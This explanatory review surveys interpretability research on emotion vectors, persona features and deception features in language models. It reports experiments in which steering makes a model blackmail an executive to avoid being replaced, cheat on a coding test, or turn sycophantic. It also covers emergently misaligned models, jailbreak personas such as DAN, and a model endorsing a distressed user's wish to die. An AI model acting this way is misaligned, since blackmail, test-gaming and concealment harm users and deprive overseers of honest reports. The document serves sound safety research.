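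The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described it. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These correlations could arise because attractive activities have pleasant descriptions, so the researchers also tested the effect of steering. They added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities, at half the average size of an activation, leaving the rest unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the conventional Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% after a 303-point loss.

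Across 35 vectors, the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85), a pattern that indiscriminate damage to the activations would not produce. But the researchers edited only the tokens describing an activity, so they changed how appealing an option was to the model and did not test whether an earlier mood affects a later choice.

In tests of misaligned behaviour, the researchers steered throughout the task, with a fifth of the strength or less. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant called Alex, which learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version too often recognises it as a test. In a second task, the model must write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can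 cheat with a formula that works for the evenly spaced numbers in the tests but not for lists in general.

| Steering, at 5% of the average activation size | Blackmail in the email scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether the mood is good or bad. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, but only because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

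An internal state can change what a model does without showing in what it writes. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." as it cheated. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list task, but its reasoning looked composed. The researchers induced the state by steering, so we can't infer from this result how often the same thing happens without it.

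### A state held in activity or rebuilt from context

Without steering, the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, so Sofroniew and colleagues call them local. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply, such as a cheerful message from someone who has put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted those in the first 20 tokens of the reply much better than the readings at the user's final punctuation did (0.87 against 0.59). According to Anthropic, when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end.

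One of the paper's experiments resembles the test with the insult and the tax forms. A user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then says they are throwing an anniversary party, in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" reading stayed slightly higher in the "good" version through the shared sentences, and the gap was pronounced at the colon before the reply. The earlier word therefore left a trace, but the experiment can't show whether the trace would outlast the subject, because the shared text is only a couple of dozen words long and is still about the marriage.

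A transformer can use an emotion represented much earlier in the text without keeping it active in between. At every token, each attention head computes two lists of numbers, a key that works like an address and a value that holds the content. The model stores both for the rest of the text. At a later token, it computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and adds the values of the best-matching keys to the current residual stream.

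Suppose a story says that Anna is terrified, continues with a train timetable for two hundred tokens, and then says, "Anna opened the door". During the timetable, the "terrified" representation may be no more active than in any other text. At the second "Anna", the attention query matches the keys from the first sentence, and their values reactivate the representation. Those keys and values stored the information throughout, so the activations during the timetable did not have to contain it.

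An emotional state held in activity would be measurable during the timetable, while one rebuilt from context would appear only where the model uses it. Both could lead to the same sentence about Anna, so the output alone wouldn't distinguish them, but the two interventions from the tax-form test could. Removing the "terrified" direction during the timetable would weaken a state held in activity but leave a rebuilt one intact. Blocking attention to the first sentence partway through the timetable would do the reverse.

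In 16 scenarios with two people in different emotional states, Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs that the model rebuilds its representation of a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again. The reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This pattern is consistent with attention retrieving the emotion at that point, but the measurements don't show how the information got there.

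The researchers also looked for an emotion vector specific to the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversations, and found none. Using dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion, they found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. These vectors were the same whether the speakers were the user and the Assistant or two generic characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2". If Claude has emotional states of its own, these vectors do not distinguish them from those of anyone else in the text.

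### The search for a lasting state

These experiments used vectors from stories with obvious emotions, which might be poorly suited to detecting a background mood. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, including tokens where that emotion was not relevant.

The researchers generated transcripts in which a preamble describes how a character feels. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, or leaves it unexpressed while talking about a neutral topic, writing a story, or discussing other people. The researchers combined all five types of transcript, extracted the activations from that character's turns, and trained a classifier to tell 15 emotions apart. They kept 10% of the data for testing.

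Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The probe was right 71% of the time when characters showed their emotions, 76% both when they hid them and when they wrote stories, and 83% when they discussed others. On neutral topics, the condition closest to the tax forms, it was right 39% of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues were reluctant to read this as evidence for a lasting state. When they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. They think that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model either represents it in a form that a linear probe can't read or keeps it implicitly in the stored keys and values.

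The low readings are stronger evidence against the probe than the lack of emotional content, because a probe for *unexpressed* emotion should sometimes fire on passages that show none. The high test scores are also hard to interpret. The probe could succeed because the model keeps attending to the preamble, which stays available throughout the transcript, or because the characters' wording reveals their emotions. Running the same turns without the preamble would measure the effect of the wording.

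The search did not find a lasting state, but Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that it did not rule one out. They suggest that a conversation may keep a consistent emotional tone because the model activates similar emotion concepts again at each step. They leave open whether the difference between this and a lasting state matters, and they warn that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of a transformer, which can look back at earlier text at any time.

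A consistent tone can also come from the model's weights. Post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant, raised Sonnet 4.5's readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" just before replies and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts correlated strongly with those on emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90). Such a tendency is present from the start of every conversation and doesn't depend on the model holding on to or looking up an earlier event.

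### Answer thrashing

Anthropic has used SAE features to study apparent distress in its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing before release, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model wavers between two answers while reasoning. In one training transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² and then wrote 48. It noticed the error each time, wrote "AAGGH", wrote that its fingers were possessed, and finally answered 48.

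The cause was probably a mistake in the answer key. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so it seems to have memorised 48 while its reasoning led to the other answer. Two tools supported this explanation. An attribution graph, which links an output to the features that contributed to it, traced the model's "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, described one token of the problem with the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

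Anthropic also found three SAE features related to emotion:

- A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, in which a model learns from rewards.
- A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually slips in speaking or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts.
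- A feature for frustration was active in some thrashing transcripts and in others where the model was stuck, such as one in which every approach to an integral led back to I = I.

Anthropic describes these features as "suggestive of internal representations of emotion", which seems about right. The feature for admitting errors may simply respond to the text, since a thrashing model keeps writing that it has made a mistake. The panic feature is more interesting because it was also active when the text showed no distress. It might mark a state that the model does not express, or its label might be too narrow and it might respond to any long, difficult reasoning. Comparing calm and distressed reasoning of equal length and difficulty would help decide between these two explanations.

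Anthropic does not report steering with these features or removing them, so it is unknown whether the panic feature prolongs the thrashing, produces the outbursts, or affects neither. The evidence suggests that the memorised answer causes the thrashing, and the panic feature could be a by-product of the conflict.

In interviews before Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic also asked the model about thrashing. One instance called it a candidate for "genuinely bad experience", because the model knows what is right and can't act on it. But the instance was describing thrashing in general. Comparing the model's report with the panic feature would require asking the model while the feature was active, and again in similar conversations where it was not.

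Anthropic studied thrashing in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, using emotion vectors instead. Thrashing appeared in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Wrong answer keys could not explain every case, since the model also got stuck on things like variable names in code. Averaged over 40 examples, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction.

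Either a lasting state or a fresh response to each new mistake could explain why these readings last as long as the thrashing does. Their return to normal suggests that the episode has little effect afterward, at least along these vectors. It would be useful to know whether the panic feature rises and falls with these readings, but Anthropic used different tools on the two models.

In another, much longer example, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get output from a tool that kept returning nothing. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually. This rise doesn't establish that the model carried desperation from one attempt to the next. Each point on Anthropic's graph is an average over 2,000 tokens, which would smooth over any gaps, much as the running averages in the Persistent SAE did. The text was also becoming more desperate, with code comments such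 as "# This is getting desperate", and a model could produce the same curve by looking back at a growing record of failure.

### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions. They might instead represent the model's situation, such as having few options left or knowing that someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would capture them anyway.

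Peiris's best evidence comes from tests in which Mythos Preview could take destructive actions. Steering with negative emotion vectors made it stop and think, but so did steering with vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism. The two kinds of vector could have the same effect if both make the model treat its situation as risky.

Peiris also argues from Mythos Preview's attempt to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during the attempt and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. Peiris finds positive emotion odd here because the model had achieved nothing. But people are also satisfied with wrong proofs they believe, so these readings fit either account.

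Peiris also argues that steering towards "desperate" changed the tone of Sonnet 4.5's output but not its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues, however, found that steering led to far more cheating with no visible change of tone. Their results do not establish what the vector represents, because steering along a direction for "no options left" could also make a model cheat.

The proposed test is to measure both SAE features and emotion vectors on the same episodes. When Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, Anthropic reported SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion vectors. When it kept failing at tasks, Anthropic reported emotion vectors but no SAE features. If features for the situation became active before the "desperate" vector rose, desperation would look more like a correlate of the situation than the cause of the cheating. If the emotion vectors stayed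 flat during concealment, a monitor that relied on them would miss the concealment.

The answer affects how to interpret a model's reports about itself. Under Peiris's account, a model that says it is desperate when the "desperate" reading is high could be right about its situation, but its emotional wording would come from how people write about such situations.

### Emotion directions in open models

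SAEs can find emotion features without a list of emotion words. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that emotion features extracted with SAEs also vary mainly in valence and arousal, which makes it less likely that this pattern is an artefact of averaging over stories. The features predicted people's emotional ratings of words in several languages. Steering with them changed the emotional tone of a model's output, though that is a more modest change than one in blackmail or cheating.

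Two studies have repeated the story method on open-weights models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original procedure as closely as possible, using 205,200 new stories from Sonnet 4.5 and the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the team ran both sets through both models.

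| Model | Author of the stories | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

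The figures are not strictly comparable, because van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and report the best layer for each combination. Still, the valence result replicated in every model. Hollowell found part of it even in Gemma 2's token embeddings, before the first layer, where the correlation was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal.

Arousal was less robust. In the smaller models, it depended on who wrote the stories. Hollowell matched the original figure, but only in later layers and with the full set of words. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal usually stopped being the second axis, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

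The valence correlation also depends on the layer. With stories written by Apertus, the correlation in Gemma-4-E4B peaked before the middle of the network and was close to zero a few layers later, even though the overall arrangement of the vectors had hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the later layer could conclude that the model has no valence axis.

Neither team steered its models or tested whether the readings last through a conversation. Hollowell did check how well the vectors locate emotion in ordinary text. The vectors picked out emotional passages fairly reliably, but the token with the strongest reading was a poor guide. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". This happened even more often with random directions, so the problem isn't specific to emotion vectors. The emotion word itself appeared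 in 148 of the top documents, but it had the strongest reading in only nine of them. If Claude's vectors behave similarly, an average over a sentence is a safer measure than the reading at any one token, and a short gap between high readings is weak evidence that a state has ended.

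## Persona features and lasting changes of character

A disposition is a tendency stored in a model's weights, like the more brooding tone that post-training gave Claude Sonnet 4.5. It returns in each new conversation, whereas a passing state arises from the text of one conversation and ends with it. Some of the best evidence from SAEs is about dispositions and comes from models that became malicious after training on a narrow set of bad answers.

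### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

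*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for quick ways to make money, and a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

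Misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and no examples of bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a score carries too little information to teach a whole malicious character, so training may draw on one the model already represents.

### Comparing a model before and after training

To find out what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues compared SAE activations before and after it.

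1. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used the same SAE on all the later models.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
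3. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
5. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
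6. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether their behaviour improved, and read the passages that activated each feature most.

Feature #10 activated most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about shelling buildings. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because GPT-4o answered like a cartoon villain when they steered the model with it. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastically bad advice.

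Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including some that are likely to give bad advice, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, which then influence the model's answers to other questions too. In support of this, steering the original model with feature #10 lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice.

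### How well the toxic persona feature detects misalignment

The increase in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had selected the feature partly for its increase in nine of those misaligned models, so the separation is less impressive than it sounds.

Two other results are more convincing because #10 rose without any answers that the grader counted as misaligned, so it was probably not just reacting to villainous text the model had written. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, #10 rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. #10 was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests than in a comparison model that did not cheat. The cheating model scored 0% on the main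 misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

This is a strong case for SAEs because the feature marks a disposition that shows across many unrelated prompts, and nobody had to name the concept in advance, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words. The researchers did already know what bad behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, #10 came 58th and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone reading down the list could have found these features without the 44 prompts, but would still have needed a known behaviour to measure when testing them by steering.

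Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues induced and suppressed emergent misalignment without an SAE, using a direction computed as a difference between averages. The SAE had the advantage of splitting the change into several features with readable labels and different effects. For example, steering with feature #10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature increased factual errors.

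### What misaligned models say about themselves

Some misaligned models referred to a bad persona in their written reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

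This evidence links persona features only indirectly to what a model writes about its persona, because the SAE features came from GPT-4o and the written reasoning came from o3-mini. A direct test would be to measure a persona feature in a reasoning model while the model writes about its persona, then suppress the feature and see whether the statements stop.

Self-ratings also change with training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 models misaligned and then retrained them on correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first step and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

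The models' self-ratings may improve faster than their behaviour. After retraining, the self-ratings of models that had learned wrong trivia answers fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Part of this gap may come from scoring harmfulness on the worst of ten answers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also describes "inverted-persona" models, which behave harmfully but identify themselves as aligned. Self-ratings can therefore be informative on average but wrong about a particular model.

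### Replications on open models

The method also works on smaller models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a version trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. They then steered the versions trained on good advice with single features.

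| Model | Highest misalignment after harmful fine-tuning | Highest misalignment from steering one feature | Label of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 62% | Harmful jailbreak persona |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 35% | Prescriptive gender morality |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 25% | Propagandistic praise |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 16% | Machiavellian strategist |

In all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusals and the assistant's identity. The researchers selected 126 features with relevant labels, and 25 of them caused misalignment when steered. In the three models with a random control, steering the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2 to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same top 200.

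The size of a feature's increase did not predict how strongly steering with it would affect the model. Ranking features by how much they changed can narrow the search, but it doesn't identify the ones with the strongest effects.

The replication also doesn't show that the same feature exists in all the models. Gemma 3's strongest feature resembles GPT-4o's #10, but the others have quite different labels. Showing that features match would require another method, such as a dictionary shared between models.

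Two other papers support the idea that fine-tuning draws on existing personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random controls. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, which is a small effect. Transfer should be much easier between models with the same pre-training than between model families.

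### The Assistant Axis

Harmful fine-tuning also weakens the model's default character. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active in the misaligned GPT-4o models. The feature whose activity fell most responds to neutral, explanatory prose, and in chats it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

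Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the default character without an SAE. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked each to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers. A second language model judged whether each answer was in character. For each role that a model played well enough, the researchers averaged the activations over the accepted answers to get a role vector. The axis is

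v = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors.

Lu and colleagues found the main direction along which each model's role vectors varied, then compared the roles' positions along it across models. These positions correlated at more than 0.92 for every pair of models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama (correlation 0.89) but less so in Gemma (below 0.61), and the third differed more.

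These correlations are for the main direction of variation, which is close but not identical to the Assistant Axis (their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model). Lu and colleagues built each model's axis separately, so although the agreement shows that the models organise characters in much the same way, it does not show that one model's axis would work in another.

Steering activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made models more likely to claim a human past or invent a new name, and steering them towards it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks.

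The researchers also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from its default. If p is the activation's position along v, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

h′ = h + (τ − p)v when p is below τ, and h′ = h otherwise.

With τ = 5, capping moves an activation at position 3 up by 2 and leaves one at position 6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four standard benchmarks.

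### Disposition or passing state

A persona feature can be active because fine-tuning has changed the model's disposition or because a prompt has put the model in a passing state. In the ordinary version of GPT-4o, feature #10 is also active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. It separates these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

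Starting a new conversation distinguishes a disposition from a state that lasts only within one conversation, because only the disposition persists. Each of Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts was in effect a new conversation, so the misaligned models did not need to carry anything from one to the next.

More training can change a disposition quickly. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Correct health advice also reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but feature #10 did not fall fully to its original level. Some of the disposition may therefore remain even when the model's answers look normal.

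Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to study temporary states. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near their default in coding and writing conversations but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama drifted as a distressed user grew attached to it, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

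Most of the gradual drift could come from what the user is saying rather than from a state building up inside the model. A regression on the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position moved from the previous reply's. User messages also reflect the earlier conversation, so this does not rule out a state that carries over. Adding the previous reply's position to the regression would show whether it improves the prediction.

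The drift can also reverse. In another conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its position on the axis dropped. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while requests for practical explanations raised it. After several such requests, Qwen was back in its normal range, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but now it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

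SAE features can show similar shifts. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature in Gemma-3-4B that stays active over stretches of a character's speech. It was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. Steering against it brought back the usual assistant style. On emotional prompts, Gemma entered this immersed mode at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

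Models may drift more in longer conversations. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, but *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, found drift in models from several developers. Compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation, did not reliably remove the drift, but a single "anchor" intervention largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The benchmark scores what models write rather than their activations, so it can't show whether drift that remained after compaction persisted inside the model or was reproduced from the shortened text.

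## Deception features and claims of experience in Llama

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied features and self-descriptions in the same model, whereas OpenAI found its persona features and the talk of a "bad boy persona" in different models. Berg and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt that leads many models to claim subjective experience, while steering it with SAE features labelled as deception or roleplay. Suppressing these features made the claims more common, and amplifying them made the claims rarer. The researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role when it *denies* having experiences.

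### The self-referential prompt

Berg and colleagues first tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without SAEs. They told each model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state, to avoid abstract, third-person explanations, and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt did not mention consciousness. After the model replied, they asked, "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" They used another language model to judge whether the answer reported an experience.

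They compared this prompt with three controls. In one they asked for a history of the Roman Empire, in another they asked for ideas about consciousness, and in the third they asked the question with no opening prompt. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which the judge found a report of experience.

| Model | No opening prompt | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Self-referential prompt |
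|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The rate of experience claims stayed high across five phrasings of the self-referential prompt. However, none of the controls includes that prompt's ban on abstract, third-person explanations. A typical denial in the controls begins "As an AI language model", which is close to what the ban excludes, so the ban might account for part of the effect. A control that asked for a running description of an imaginary candle flame, with the same ban, would help separate the ban's effect from that of self-reference.

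Claude 4 Opus is an exception, since it apparently reported experience every time, even without an opening prompt. But the paper's sample answers for that condition are uncertain, such as "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience," so either they are untypical or the judge counted uncertainty as a report. Berg and colleagues think that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training, which would explain the low figure of 22%. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which measured denials in 115 models, found the opposite pattern. A consciousness-themed prompt lowered the later denial rate from 63% to 52% when a model's first answer was a denial, and from 16% to 10% when it was not.

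Berg and colleagues also asked the seven models to describe their current state in five adjectives. The answers were more alike after the self-referential prompt (average cosine similarity 0.657) than after the history prompt (0.628) or the other controls (0.587 and 0.603). They take this as evidence against roleplay, because they would expect separately trained models to invent different characters. But the difference from the history control is small, and several of the shared adjectives, such as "focused", "present", "disciplined" and "self-referential", come almost directly from the prompt.

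Their last experiment comes closer to testing persistence. After the self-referential prompt, the models worked on 50 paradoxes, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it is false, and then reflected on whether the puzzle caused any inner conflict. Their reflections scored higher for self-awareness than those in all three controls. The prompt was still in the context, though, so the models could have attended to it without carrying any state forward.

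### Steering with six features

For the SAE experiment, Berg and colleagues used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire is an interpretability company. They chose features with labels related to deception and roleplay, but do not say how they searched or how many features they considered. After the self-referential prompt, they asked Llama, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. They steered one feature at a time, at 13 strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten seeds per strength.

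A web page by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gives the results for each feature. The table shows how many of the ten runs ended in a claim to be conscious.

| Label of the feature | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
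| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 85% | 73% | 30% | 12% | 10% |

The best-known result comes from steering several features at once. In each trial, Berg and colleagues picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed them all, with values between −0.6 and −0.4, or amplified them all, with values between +0.4 and +0.6. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 suppression trials and 16% of the 50 amplification trials.

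Most of this contrast comes from suppression, since the rate without steering was only 30% and amplification could lower it by at most 30 points. The 30% is uncertain because it seems to rest on only ten runs, as the unsteered value is the same for every feature. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

Berg and colleagues suppressed the features by adding a negative multiple of each feature's direction to the activation, rather than by setting the features to zero. This pushes the activation away from that direction even if the feature was not already active, so "suppression" is a slightly misleading word.

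Berg and colleagues then applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time under suppression and 20% under amplification, and they were more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features track honesty in general. The features clearly affect more than talk about consciousness. But the paper gives no score for the unsteered model, and if that score is above 44%, both kinds of steering made Llama less truthful.

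### The argument against roleplay

Llama claimed to be conscious less often when its roleplay features were amplified. If it made these claims because it was playing a part for the user, they should have become more frequent. Berg and colleagues infer that Llama's denials are more likely to be a performance than its claims are.

The inference assumes that a roleplay feature makes a model more likely to play whichever part the context suggests. The feature might instead push the model towards a particular part, such as the unfeeling machine, which is also a stock character. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could imitate human self-descriptions from its training text without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay features would not activate.

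The argument also depends on the features' labels, and the feature with the strongest effect, labeled "concealing artificial nature", doesn't fit its label well. If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying it should make Llama hide that it is a machine. Instead, amplifying it eliminated the claims to be conscious, and suppressing it produced them every time. The paper's sample answers from amplified runs tend to stress artificiality, as in "I am a machine processing language", though the paper doesn't match these answers to particular features.

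Other samples are about fakery. In one, Llama writes that its words are "a fabrication of awareness", and in another that it is designed "to maintain the illusion of awareness". These samples suggest a simpler explanation for the effect of amplification: it brings the theme of pretence into whatever Llama writes. If someone then asks Llama whether it is conscious, it would tend to write that its awareness is fake, which counts as a denial.

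That explains the fall under amplification better than the larger rise under suppression. Negation could explain both. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input, to find the features that occur most often when a model deceives. Two of the top ten had labels about negation, and others were about data privacy and secrecy. If Llama's deception features also partly represent negation, amplifying them would favour "No, I am not" and suppressing them would favour "Yes, I am". No one has tested this on the six features.

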